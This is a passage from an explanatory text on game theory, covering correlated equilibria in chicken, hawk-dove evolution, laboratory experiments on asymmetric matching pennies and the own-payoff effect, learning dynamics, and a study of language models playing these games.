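| Very good: both swerve 4/5, one-sided wins 1/10 each | 0 | 1/9 | 6.80 | 60% | 5.35 |

The first three schemes are correlated equilibria. The fourth is not, because a player who is told to swerve thinks the other will almost certainly swerve too, and so prefers to go straight. People who ignored the recommendations and played the mixed equilibrium would have matched them between 48% and 58% of the time, depending on the scheme. People followed the good and Nash recommendations clearly more often than that. They followed the very good ones hardly more often, so they weren't simply doing as they were told. They followed the bad ones only a little more often, although doing so is a best reply if the other player follows them too.

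The rates at which people followed each recommendation help to explain this. In the bad scheme, they followed "straight" 48% of the time and "swerve" 63% of the time. If players ignored advice independently, someone who heard "straight" faced about a 40% chance that the opponent would go straight. At that threshold, going straight and swerving do equally well, so there was nothing to gain by obeying. In the good scheme the chance was only 27%, so going straight was still the better choice. Advice is worth following only if enough other people follow it, and there is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores it.

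Even the good recommendations brought little benefit. Average payoffs were 5.39 without recommendations and 5.44 with the good ones, far below the 6.33 players would have averaged by always following them. Duffy and Feltovich found no significant differences in payoffs between the four schemes, but with four sessions per scheme, they could have detected only large differences.

A later study by Bone and colleagues (2024), which Forges and Ray describe, points to the same fragility. It again used three equally likely outcomes, with payoffs chosen so that a player gains exactly 3 by following either recommendation if the other player follows theirs. Yet people followed "swerve" only 75% of the time and "straight" only 65%. In that game, going straight is better than swerving only if the probability that the other player goes straight is below 1/4. A player who heard "straight" knew that the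 other had heard "swerve", but players who heard "swerve" went straight a quarter of the time, so obeying "straight" brought no gain on average. Someone who heard "swerve" still gained about 2.4 on average by obeying.

### Hawks, doves and owners

Biologists study chicken as a contest between animals. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) credits John Maynard Smith and George Price (1973) and Maynard Smith's later book (1982) with applying game theory to inherited strategies, which need no conscious reasoning. In their hawk-dove game, two animals meet over a resource. A hawk fights for it, and a dove retreats from a hawk but shares with another dove. If injury would harm an animal more than the resource would benefit it, the game is chicken, with hawk as going straight and dove as swerving. In the laboratory version used in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman,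 2011), two hawks get 0 each, two doves get 9 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 15 and the dove gets 3.

Suppose all the animals belong to one population, meet at random and can't tell who is Row and who is Column. If a share s of them are hawks, a hawk gets 15(1 − s) on average and a dove gets 3s + 9(1 − s), so the hawk's advantage is 6 − 9s. When half are hawks, hawks get 7.5 and doves 6, so hawks become more common. When 80% are hawks, hawks get 3 and doves 4.2, so hawks become rarer. From any mixed starting point, the share moves to 2/3, the rate in the mixed equilibrium. This holds for any process in which the strategy with the higher average payoff spreads, whether through breeding, imitation or learning.

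Maynard Smith and Price's criterion gives the same answer. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants can't invade a population that uses it. This requires that the mutant does worse than the established strategy against the established strategy or, if the two do equally well, that the established strategy does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. Every strategy does equally well against the two-thirds mix, so the mix has to meet the second condition. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability m, the mix earns 9(2/3 − m)² more than the mutant does against itself, which is positive for every m other than 2/3.

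The population is stable here, but no individual has a reason to mix. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) points out that in hawk-dove, if the share of hawks is slightly above the equilibrium, playing dove is strictly better than the mix. Someone who believes the share is slightly away from equilibrium should therefore choose one action outright, and such choices bring the population back to 2/3.

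Now suppose Row players come from one population and Column players from another, and each meets only members of the other group. Let the shares of hawks be r among the Row players and c among the Column players. Row's advantage from playing hawk is 6 − 9c, and Column's is 6 − 9r. Both are zero when r and c are 2/3, so the mixed equilibrium still exists. If chance moves r up to 0.70 and c down to 0.64, however, hawks have an advantage of 0.24 among the Row players and a disadvantage of 0.30 among the Column players. Hawks then become more common among Row players and less common among Column players, and each change increases the incentive for the other. The process ends when all Row players are hawks and all Column players are doves.

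Within a single population, an excess of hawks shrinks because players meet hawks more often and do better by backing down. If the players instead come from two separate populations, an excess of hawks in one gives players in the other a reason to back down. The four rectangles of the belief square now describe how the populations actually behave. If one population is above its line and the other below, the two move towards a pure equilibrium and stay in that rectangle. If both are above or both below, they eventually move into one of the other two rectangles, unless they are balanced exactly enough to reach the mixed equilibrium.

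A single population can get the same result if the two players in each contest can see a difference between themselves. Maynard Smith's example is a rule to play hawk when you own the resource and dove when you are the intruder. If everyone follows it and is the owner half the time, each gets 15 as owner and 3 as intruder, an average of 9. An animal that always plays hawk in that population averages 7.5, because it gets 0 in every fight with an owner. One that always plays dove averages 6. Neither can spread, since both do worse than animals that follow the rule. Those animals also get much more than the 5 each would get in the mixed equilibrium.

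The same arithmetic applies to the opposite rule, in which owners retreat and intruders take over, but that rule is very rare. The usual rule appears even when ownership gives little or no physical advantage. *Common Knowledge and Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, explains this difference using the fact that owners sometimes do have an advantage, together with what each side believes about the other's beliefs. Whatever its origin, the usual rule requires both animals to agree on which of them is the owner, because they fight if each believes it is.

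### One population against two in the laboratory

Oprea and colleagues tested the contrast directly. They ran eight sessions, nearly all with 12 students, and each session had 20 two-minute periods. Players could switch between actions labelled A and B at any moment and see their earnings change as they did. In half the periods everyone played against everyone else, and in the other half the players were split into two groups and each player faced only the other group. Players knew that both arrangements were possible but not which one was in use, and the screen looked the same in each.

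With one population, the share of hawks reached 2/3 within seconds and stayed there. With two, it also jumped to about 2/3 or above, but then fell about halfway to the predicted 1/2 as the groups separated. By the end of a period, the gap between the groups' shares of hawks was about 60 percentage points with two populations. With one, it was 23 points, close to the roughly 21 that chance alone would produce. The same people in the same groups behaved differently without knowing that the matching had changed, so they could not have agreed on who would give way.

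Players earned about 55% of the possible total in the one-population periods and 77% in the two-population periods, but earnings were much more unequal with two populations. The two populations did not separate completely into hawks and doves, as one or two of the roughly six players in the dovish group still played hawk. Oprea and colleagues suggest that the early surge in hawkish play was a kind of vendetta that faded as it became expensive.

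History also strongly affected which equilibrium the groups in their experiment reached. Players started each period with randomly assigned actions. When these put the groups in the rectangle of the pure equilibrium they had approached in the previous period, the groups returned to it in about 90% of cases. When the starting actions favoured the opposite equilibrium, the groups ended up at either one about equally often. Starting points in the other two rectangles made no detectable difference, and the groups usually returned to the previous equilibrium.

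Earlier experiments had found much less separation. In Friedman's (1996) experiment, as summarized by Oprea and colleagues, play with two populations came within one player of the pure equilibrium in only 14% of cases, but people played each game for just 10 to 16 rounds. Separation was also limited in the rounds without advice in Duffy and Feltovich's study. After 20 rounds, seven of the 16 sessions were close to the mixed equilibrium, and the other nine leaned towards one of the pure ones.

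Unequal payoffs may make it easier to settle who gives way. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq argue that when two populations compete for a scarce resource, making one stronger does not necessarily worsen coordination failures, although people often assume it does.

### Learning from past play

Two drivers who meet repeatedly can also form beliefs from each other's past choices. In the simplest model, fictitious play, each driver takes the share of past rounds in which the other went straight as the probability that they will do so next, and chooses a best reply. Suppose both drivers in the running game begin as if they had seen the other go straight once and swerve once, and go straight when indifferent. Both beliefs start at 1/2, so both drivers go straight and crash. After four crashes both beliefs are 5/6, which is above the threshold at which Row swerves,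 4/5, but below Column's, 8/9. Row now swerves, while Column, who has more to gain from going straight, continues to do so. Each later round makes Row more confident that Column will go straight and Column more confident that Row will swerve, so they repeat these choices.

If the drivers are identical, this never happens. With the hawk-dove payoffs above and the same starting beliefs, they crash twice, both swerve once, and repeat this cycle forever. Each sees the other go straight two-thirds of the time, so their beliefs approach those of the mixed equilibrium and match the other's average behaviour. But their average payoff is only 3 per round, compared with 5 in the mixed equilibrium, because they always make the same choice and neither notices the pattern.

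A little inertia is enough to break this symmetry. Suppose each driver repeats their last action with probability 1/2 and otherwise plays a best reply to what the other just did. After a crash or a mutual swerve, there is an even chance that exactly one of them changes action, which puts them in a pure equilibrium. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) cites a result by Young (2004) that best replies with inertia reach a pure equilibrium in every weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any profile, some sequence of best replies by one player at a time leads to a pure equilibrium, and in chicken one reply is enough.

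Recent theory explains why two separate learners rarely settle on the mixed equilibrium. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, consider players who adjust towards higher payoffs without knowing each other's payoffs. Earlier work had shown that, under standard rules of this kind, play returns to an equilibrium after a small disturbance only if each player's choice there is strictly better than the alternatives. Both pure equilibria of chicken meet this condition. So and Ma use a weaker condition that some mixed equilibria also meet, but only if the players could not all do better together once constants that don't affect best replies are removed from their payoffs. In the reduced chicken table with thresholds of 4/5 and 8/9, the mixed equilibrium gives Row −4/5 and Column −8/9, while either pure equilibrium gives both of them 0. The mixed equilibrium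 therefore fails even the weaker condition, and learners who drift away from it are moving towards higher payoffs in the reduced table.

*A Note on Learnable Nash Equilibrium* (2026) assigns each equilibrium of a symmetric one-population game an index of +1 or −1, and the indices in each game sum to +1. It proves that in almost all such games, every equilibrium with index +1 is stable under some simple adjustment process. In a single population without roles, chicken has only the mixed equilibrium, so that equilibrium must have index +1.

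Learning can also lead to correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Forges and Ray point to regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000. A player calculates how much higher their payoff would have been if they had used the other action every time they used the current one, and the larger the difference, the more likely they are to switch. If everyone does this, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The identical drivers above could not stay in their cycle under this rule, because each would notice that swerving would have raised their payoff by 3 every time they went straight. But the set contains all three Nash equilibria of chicken and many other correlated equilibria, so the result doesn't predict who will give way.

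Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, get a prediction by assuming that players also change their beliefs when they are dissatisfied with their earnings. Players hold a belief for many rounds, compare it with what the opponent did, and replace it if the two don't fit. They may replace even a belief that fits, especially if they are earning little. When all players are equally sensitive to low earnings, play spends most of its time near the equilibrium in which the worst-off player does best. In the running chicken example, that is the mixed equilibrium, where the worst-off player, Column, gets 10/9, compared with 1 for the loser in either pure equilibrium. Adding constants to the payoffs matters here because it changes how satisfied each player is.

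The laboratory evidence favours the pure equilibria. By the same measure, the players in Oprea and colleagues' experiment should have preferred the mixed equilibrium, where everyone gets 5, to a pure one, where half of them get 3. Players in the dovish group could see that the other side was earning more, yet their group became more dovish. Once nearly everyone on the other side plays hawk, a single dove who switches to hawk gets less than 3, and many doves would have to switch at once to return to the mixed equilibrium.

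## Asymmetric matching pennies: one equilibrium, one supporting belief, and what players choose

In chicken, players who learn from experience tend to move towards one of two pure equilibria. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, because best replies cycle through all four cells. In the asymmetric version, Row wins 5 if both players show Tails and 1 if both show Heads. Column wins 5 if Row shows Heads and Column shows Tails, and 1 if Row shows Tails and Column shows Heads.

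| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: Tails** | 0, 1 | 5, 0 |

As in chicken, neither player can be the only one to mix in equilibrium, so both must mix and be indifferent between Heads and Tails. If Column shows Heads with probability p, Row expects p from Heads and 5(1 − p) from Tails, so Row is indifferent when p = 5/6. If Row shows Heads with probability q, Column expects 1 − q from Heads and 5q from Tails, so Column is indifferent when q = 1/6. In the only equilibrium, Column shows Heads with probability 5/6, Row shows Heads with probability 1/6, and each has an expected payoff of 5/6.

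Row seldom shows Heads in equilibrium because Column can win 5 only when Row shows Heads. If Row showed Heads more than one time in six, Column would show Tails every time. Similarly, Column seldom shows Tails because Row can win 5 only when Column shows Tails. The usual result is that Row shows Tails, Column shows Heads, and Column wins 1, which happens with probability 25/36, or about 69%. As in chicken, each player's mix depends only on the other's payoffs. If Row's prize for two Tails doubled to 10, Column would show Heads 10/11 of the time, and Row would still show Heads 1/6 of the time.

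### What the players must believe

| Row, Column | Row's belief | Column's belief | Share of the square | Chance in equilibrium | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Heads | p ≥ 5/6 | q ≤ 1/6 | 1/36 | 5/36 | Column |
| Heads, Tails | p ≥ 5/6 | q ≥ 1/6 | 5/36 | 1/36 | Row |
| Tails, Tails | p ≤ 5/6 | q ≥ 1/6 | 25/36 | 5/36 | Column |
| Tails, Heads | p ≤ 5/6 | q ≤ 1/6 | 5/36 | 25/36 | Row |

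For most pairs of beliefs in the square, both players show Tails, because each can win 5 that way. Row shows Tails unless at least 5/6 sure that Column will show Heads, and Column shows Tails unless at least 5/6 sure that Row will show Tails too. Two players who know nothing about each other, and think Heads and Tails equally likely, both show Tails, so Row wins 5.

Correct beliefs don't support any of the four pure profiles, but some profiles require a much bigger mistake than others. When both players show Tails, Row can be correctly certain of Column's choice, and Column needs to be only slightly wrong, since a 1/6 chance that Row shows Heads is enough to make Tails a best reply. When both show Heads, Column must be at least 5/6 sure that Row will show Tails. When the coins differ, Row has to be wrong. If Row shows Tails and Column shows Heads, Row needs to have given Column's Tails only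 a 1/6 chance. If Row shows Heads and Column shows Tails, Row must have been at least 5/6 sure that Column would show Heads.

As in chicken, only one pair of beliefs supports the mixed equilibrium, here p = 5/6 and q = 1/6. Those beliefs are correct, but a tiny change in belief ends the mixing. Row should always show Tails at p = 0.83 and always show Heads at p = 0.84.

Each profile's share of the square equals the equilibrium chance of the next profile in the cycle of best replies. For example, the beliefs that lead both players to show Tails fill 25/36 of the square. If both show Tails, Column would switch to Heads, and the resulting outcome has a 25/36 chance in equilibrium. As in chicken, the shares and chances are linked because each player's threshold is also the other's equilibrium rate. Here, though, the pair of choices that most beliefs support differs from the pair that equilibrium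 play usually produces.

### Equilibrium play and safe play

If Row doubts that Column will mix as predicted, Row's equilibrium mix gives little protection, as its payoffs against each of Column's choices show.

| Row's strategy | If Column shows Heads | If Column shows Tails | If Column uses the equilibrium mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1/6 of the time (equilibrium) | 1/6 | 25/6 | 5/6 |
| Heads 5/6 of the time (maximin) | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
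| Always Heads | 1 | 0 | 5/6 |
| Always Tails | 0 | 5 | 5/6 |

Row's maximin strategy is to show Heads five times in six, which has an expected payoff of 5/6 whatever Column does. Row's equilibrium mix has the same expected payoff if Column mixes as predicted, but its payoff can fall to 1/6 if Column doesn't. By playing the equilibrium mix, Row therefore gives up a guaranteed expected payoff of 5/6 without gaining anything if the prediction is right. Column doesn't have this problem in this table, because its equilibrium and maximin mixes are both to show Heads five times in six. It would if Row's prize for two Tails were 10, because Column's equilibrium probability of Heads would rise to 10/11 while its maximin probability stayed at 5/6.

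The two mixes always coincide in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because the mix that keeps Column indifferent also holds Column to the lowest payoff Row can impose, which secures the most for Row. In the running game, Column's payoffs aren't the reverse of Row's, so keeping Column indifferent doesn't protect Row's payoff.

Daniel Ellsberg thought maximin too timid even for zero-sum games. In *Theory of the Reluctant Duelist* (1956), he argued that it suits a player who would rather not be in the game and mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. In 1972, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler examined a two-by-two game in which the safe mix differs from the equilibrium mix, and said they did not know which to recommend. John Harsanyi called such games unprofitable because equilibrium gives the players no more than they could guarantee themselves, and in his early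 theory he advised them to play safe. But the theory he published with Reinhard Selten in 1988 always selects an equilibrium.

The main argument for equilibrium is that good advice should still be good when everyone knows it. Suppose the standard advice to Row were to play maximin, showing Heads five times in six. A Column who knew this would always show Tails and expect 25/6, five times the equilibrium payoff. A Row who expected that would ignore the advice and show Tails too, for a sure 5. So the players can't both follow maximin and correctly expect each other to.

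This argument is right about what two well-informed players could expect of each other, but it doesn't show that playing safe would hurt Row. Even if Column exploits the maximin mix, Row still gets 5/6. Playing safe is therefore reasonable if Row has no idea what Column will do, but if Row does have an idea, there is little reason to use either mix. At p = 0.7, for example, Row's expected payoff is 1.5 from Tails, about 1.37 from the equilibrium mix and 0.83 from the maximin mix.

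*When are mixed equilibria relevant?* (Friedman and Zhao, 2021) reports laboratory experiments on two games in which the equilibrium and maximin mixes differ. Equilibrium predicted choices better than maximin in every version of the experiment, and did fairly well when each player's payoff depended on the average choice of the opposing group. When players met in random pairs, however, assuming that everyone chooses each action half the time usually gave better predictions than equilibrium.

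### Following the bigger prize

If equilibrium describes behaviour, raising one of Row's prizes should change Column's choices but not Row's. Experimenters have tested this mainly with games in which only Row's prizes are unequal. In the simplest design, Row gets a large prize at (Top, Left) and 1 at (Bottom, Right), Column gets 1 in the other two cells, and all other payoffs are 0.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
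|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Column's two prizes are equal, so Row must choose Top half the time to keep Column indifferent, however large X is. Column should choose Left with probability 1/(1 + X), which is 1/2 when X is 1, 1/5 when X is 4 and 1/10 when X is 9.

Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, ran the game with those three values of X and 16 people in each version. Players kept the same role for more than 50 rounds and were matched with opponents at random. They stated how many times they would use each action over the next ten rounds, which should have made mixing easy. People chose each action about half the time when X was 1, but Row chose Top more than half the time when X was larger. This is the own-payoff effect, in which players choose an action more often when their own payoff from it rises, even though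 the mixed equilibrium predicts no change.

The effect did not quickly disappear with practice. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) reproduces the figures for the version with X = 4. Row chose Top 53% of the time in the first 16 rounds, 57% in the next 16 and 61% in the third 16. The share fell to 46% in the last four rounds, but four rounds with 16 people are too few to show that the effect had gone. Column chose Left 37%, 39% and 30% of the time in the three longer blocks, compared with a predicted 20%.

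The best-known figures come from *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001). Each person played a game only once. Column got 80 cents when the choices mismatched and 40 when they matched. Row got 40 cents for a mismatch, 80 for Bottom and Right, and 80, 320 or 44 for Top and Left, depending on the version of the game. The table compares the players' choices with the equilibrium mix and, for Row, with the maximin mix.

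| Row's prize for Top and Left | Top: maximin | Top: equilibrium | Top: chosen | Left: equilibrium | Left: chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 12.5% | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 91% | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

When the prizes are even, the equilibrium fits the choices very well, as would any theory that treats Top and Bottom alike. With uneven prizes, nearly all the Row players chose the action that could bring them the most. Maximin is even further off than equilibrium. A cautious Row player would choose Top less often when its prize rises, because a small chance of 320 is enough to raise the average.

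Row players chose well against the Column players they faced, so their choices don't show that they looked only at their own prizes. The 50 participants in each game made 25 pairs, so the 16% of Column players who chose Left were four people. Against those 25 Column players, Top was worth 84.8 cents on average and Bottom 73.6. In the game with the prize of 44, where 20 of the 25 Column players chose Left, Bottom was worth 48 cents and Top 43.2.

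With a prize of 320, however, Top was only narrowly the best reply. If one of the four Column players who chose Left had chosen Right instead, Bottom would have been worth 75.2 cents and Top 73.6. Those four would have done better with Right, because against Row players who nearly all chose Top, Right paid 78.4 cents on average and Left 41.6. So Top was the best reply only because a few Column players did not play their own best reply. If they had all foreseen Row's choices, they would all have chosen Right, and Row should have chosen Bottom.

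In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) had groups of 12 people play 50 rounds of games like Ochs's for money. They varied the size of the payoffs as well as their unevenness. The shares below are averages across groups.

| Row's two prizes | Column's prize | Groups | Top: equilibrium | Top: chosen | Left: equilibrium | Left: chosen |
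|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 | 10 | 6 | 50% | 64% | 10% | 23% |
| 90 and 10 | 40 | 4 | 50% | 63% | 10% | 25% |
| 360 and 40 | 40 | 4 | 50% | 59% | 10% | 26% |
| 40 and 10 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 55% | 20% | 33% |

Row chose Top more than half the time in 15 of these 16 cases. In the two groups that played both the first game and the last, Row chose Top less often when its prize was 40 than when it was 90 (46% versus 64% in one group, 64% versus 68% in the other). Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by four made little difference. Equilibrium implies no difference, but so do many other theories, and some models of mistakes fitted to these data predict one.

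The own-payoff effect is much smaller here than in Goeree and Holt's one-shot games, where Row's choices were more than 40 percentage points from equilibrium. Someone who plays once has no occasion to mix, so if most people find the same action more attractive, nearly everyone chooses it. Over the 50 rounds here, a player can try both actions and see how opponents respond.

As in the one-shot games, Top was the more profitable choice for Row. With prizes of 90 and 10 and Column choosing Left 23% of the time, Top earned about 20.7 a round on average and Bottom 7.7. Column's choices of Left are harder to explain, because Row chose Top 64% of the time, which gave Right a 64% chance of winning Column's prize and Left only 36%. We can't tell from the choices alone whether Column players misjudged Row or judged correctly and still chose badly.

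### Are players just avoiding risk?

All these predictions treat a prize of 90 as worth nine times as much as a prize of 10. Most people are averse to risk, which economists describe by assuming that each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. If Row values money by its square root, for example, 90 is worth only three times as much as 10, and Row is indifferent when Column chooses Left 1/4 of the time instead of 1/10.

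Square-root values fit Column's choices well. They predict that Column will choose Left 25% of the time in McKelvey and colleagues' first three games and 33% in the fourth. The actual shares were 23%, 25%, 26% and 33%.

But risk aversion doesn't change Row's equilibrium choices. Column's payoff in these games is either a fixed prize or nothing, and a risk-averse player still wants the better chance of the prize. Row must therefore choose Top half the time in equilibrium, whatever Column's attitude to risk. The same holds in Goeree and Holt's games, where Column always gets either 40 or 80, so risk aversion can't produce an equilibrium in which 96% of Row players choose Top. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) make this point about Ochs's data in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*. They conclude that risk aversion alone can't account for own-payoff effects, although it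 can improve a model that also allows for mistakes.

They also designed a game in which each player has a safe action and a risky one, with payoffs in cents.

| | Column: Left (safe) | Column: Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Row: Bottom (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

This game is another version of matching pennies, in which the best replies form a cycle and the only equilibrium is mixed. If players care only about average earnings, in equilibrium Row chooses Top 53% of the time and Column chooses Left 47% of the time, so each chooses the risky action about as often as the safe one. Six groups of 10 to 12 people played the game for ten rounds. Column players chose their safe action, Left, 65% of the time overall and more than half the time in every group, while Row players chose their safe action only 47% of the time.

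When Column chooses Left 65% of the time, Row earns an average of 244 cents from Bottom and only 186 from Top. Column's caution therefore makes Bottom less risky for Row, so Row's apparent boldness doesn't mean that Row players liked risk. Square-root values again predict only one player's choices correctly. They correctly predict that Column will choose Left 65% of the time, but their prediction that Row will choose Top 35% of the time is 12 points too low.

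The people who played this game also made ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one with the same four amounts of money. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would have chosen the safe lottery four times. About 70% of people chose it more often than that, and six times was the most common number. Goeree and colleagues estimate somewhat stronger risk aversion from the game than the average from the lotteries, but the two estimates are similar enough to suggest that the players' risk aversion is real rather than an assumption added to make the theory fit.

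Ochs had tried to remove the effect of risk aversion by paying people in tickets for a lottery with a fixed prize. Each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of winning, so in theory risk aversion should not affect people's choices. But when Goeree and colleagues fitted their model to his data, they found almost the same degree of risk aversion as in the games that paid cash. Either the tickets did not work as intended, or the model's estimate of risk aversion reflects something else.

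### An exception in Beijing

*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China (2023)* reports a repetition of Goeree and Holt's two uneven games with very different results. People at Tsinghua University played versions of the games for 50 rounds each. When opponents changed, Row players chose Top 53% of the time if it had the large prize and 40% if it had the small one, compared with 96% and 8% in the American one-shot games. Row still chose Top more often when it paid more, but the difference was 13 percentage points instead of 88. When pairs stayed together for all 50 rounds, Row chose the action with the large prize slightly less than half the time.

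Row players could have earned more by departing from equilibrium play. In the first game, Column chose Left about 27% of the time, more than twice the equilibrium rate, so Top paid Row an average of 11.4 and Bottom 6.9. Row players chose the two almost equally often and earned about 2.1 less per round than if they had always chosen Top. That near-equal split is an average across players who differed widely, some of whom rarely chose Top while others usually did.

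The article suggests that people from collectivist cultures may find it easier to see a game from the other player's side. It also mentions the intense competition Chinese students face. But these sessions had no American group for comparison, and training in game theory is a simpler possible explanation. All the participants said they had heard of game theory and about a third had taken a course in it, while McKelvey and colleagues had recruited people with little or no training. Row players who had taken a course were somewhat closer to equilibrium, though the evidence for this is weak. The result is a good reason not to treat the size of the own-payoff effect as fixed, but it doesn't yet show what makes the effect smaller.

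### Tennis players and penalty takers

Professional tennis players play something like matching pennies when they serve left or right and the receiver tries to guess which, and footballers taking penalties do much the same against goalkeepers. In equilibrium each direction should succeed equally often, since otherwise the player should use the better one more. Foster's *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reviews work on tennis by Walker and Wooders and on penalties by Chiappori and colleagues and by Palacios-Huerta, and notes that these professionals come closer to the equilibrium mix than people in laboratories do.

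Practice and high stakes probably help, but sport is also an easier test. One side's success in a rally or a penalty is the other's failure, so the game is close to zero-sum, and the equilibrium mix is also the safe one. A goalkeeper therefore doesn't have to choose, as Row does in the running game, between a mix that keeps the opponent indifferent and a mix that guarantees a good average. Sport also doesn't show how players would respond if one payoff, such as a striker's reward for scoring on the left, were multiplied by four.

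### Language models as players

Foster also ran a new version of Goeree and Holt's experiment with six language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, as the players. Row's prize for Top and Left was two, four or eight times a base amount, and the lowest and highest prizes had the same proportions as the prizes of 80 and 320. Each decision took place in a fresh conversation, with no payment and no instruction to randomize. When the models reasoned before answering, all six chose Top more often as its prize rose. At the highest prize they chose it in 95 to 99.7% of replies, similar to the 96% among people. When the prizes were even, the models playing Row nearly always picked whichever action was listed first. They chose Top about half the time, as in the equilibrium, only because Foster varied the order of the options.

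In a sample of replies to the uneven games, every one from the models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and every one from Claude Haiku 5.5 playing as Column, worked out the equilibrium mix and then gave a reason for choosing one action, so ignorance of the theory doesn't explain this. Either action is a best reply to an opponent who uses the equilibrium mix, so choosing one isn't an error in a single decision. But a model that reasons its way to the same action every time is easy to predict. The models also failed at a simpler task with no opponent, in which the instructions gave the probabilities to use. When told to choose one option with probability 2/3, for example, they nearly always chose it.

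A tool that supplied random numbers largely fixed the simpler task, but in the game it helped only the models that used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 drew a number for nearly every decision and GPT-6 Luna did so in 85% of the uneven games, and the own-payoff effect almost disappeared for both. Gemma 4 used the tool for 98% of its decisions when the prizes were even but only 7% when they were uneven, and it kept choosing the action with the bigger prize. Foster estimates that, against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied the model's past choices could earn roughly 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff, even when the model had the tool. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

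## Dominant strategies, rationalisable choices and the size of belief sets

In asymmetric matching pennies, only one pair of beliefs supports the equilibrium, and a small error in either player's belief ends the mixing. When both players have a dominant strategy, they play the equilibrium however wrong their beliefs about each other are.

### When beliefs stop mattering

The small game from Goeree and Louis in which Down is dominant for Row is an example, because Right is also dominant for Column.

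| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Up** | 1, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row: Down** | 4, 5 | 3, 8 |

If p is the probability that Column picks Left, Down is better for Row by 1 + 2p on average. If q is the probability that Row picks Up, Right is better for Column by q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, on average. Both advantages are at least 1 at every belief. Row would be indifferent only at p = −1/2 and Column only at q = 3/2, so neither threshold line crosses the square. Every pair of beliefs therefore supports only the profile (Down, Right).

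Down and Right is an equilibrium because the whole square includes the corner where both beliefs are correct, p = 0 and q = 0. But the players' beliefs don't need to be near that corner. If Row is certain that Column will pick Left, and Column is certain that Row will pick Up, both are wrong but they still play Down and Right.

The same holds with more players. Apt (2011), in *A Primer on Strategic Games*, describes a prisoner's dilemma for any number of people, in which each gets a fixed amount for every other person who cooperates, plus a bonus for not cooperating. With ten people, 2 for each cooperator and a bonus of 1, everyone gets 18 if all cooperate and 1 if nobody does. Each person gets 1 more by not cooperating, whatever the other nine do, so every belief about them supports that choice. A choice can therefore have a complete belief set even when everyone would do much better if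 all chose differently.

If only one player has a dominant strategy, the other's belief still matters. In the earlier example where Column drives an armoured lorry, only Row has a threshold, at 4/5, so a single vertical line divides the square. Beliefs to the left of the line, 4/5 of the square, lead to a crash. Beliefs to the right, the other 1/5, lead to the game's only equilibrium, in which Row swerves and Column goes straight. If Row's prize for winning were 101 instead of 6, the threshold would be 99/100 and only 1% of the square would support the equilibrium, even though Column's dominant strategy would be just as obvious.

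### From chicken to the prisoner's dilemma

The lorry raises the crash payoff for one driver. Suppose instead that both drivers in the running chicken game get c from a crash, rather than the original 0. Row now gains 1 − c by swerving if Column goes straight, and still gains 4 by going straight if Column swerves. Row's threshold is therefore 4/(5 − c), and by the same reasoning Column's is 8/(9 − c). As long as c is at most 1, the beliefs that lead both drivers to go straight take up a share of the square equal to the product of the two thresholds.

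| Crash payoff c | Row's threshold | Column's threshold | Share supporting both Straight | Is both Straight an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 11% | No |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 71% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 84% | No |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 96% | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| 1.5 | None | None | 100% | Yes, the only one |

The share of belief pairs that lead to a crash grows smoothly with c, but both drivers going straight becomes an equilibrium only when c reaches 1. At c = 0.99, the share is 99.6%, but the crash isn't an equilibrium because a driver who is certain that the other will go straight gains 0.01 by swerving.

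The change at c = 1 is less abrupt than it looks. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver goes straight with a probability equal to the other's threshold, so as c approaches 1, both drivers go straight almost every time. At c = 0.99, they crash 99.6% of the time in this equilibrium. At c = 1, it becomes the equilibrium in which both always go straight. A driver who is certain the other will go straight is then indifferent between going straight and swerving, and every profile in which at least one driver goes straight with probability 1 is an equilibrium.

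If c is above 1, going straight is dominant for both drivers. If c is between 1 and 2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer mutual swerving to the crash they end up with. Above 2 there is no dilemma, because both prefer the crash to mutual swerving. In a contest of brinkmanship, c is above 1 for a government that would rather fight than back down alone. Throwing out the steering wheel has no effect on such an opponent, because their choice doesn't depend on what they expect the other side to do.

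### Actions that no belief supports

In a two-by-two game, some belief supports each action unless the other action strictly dominates it. With three actions, one can have no supporting belief even though neither of the others is always better. The following game, from a 2018 preprint of Goeree and Louis's paper, is symmetric, so each player faces the same choice.

| | Column: R | Column: B | Column: Y |
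|---|---|---|---|
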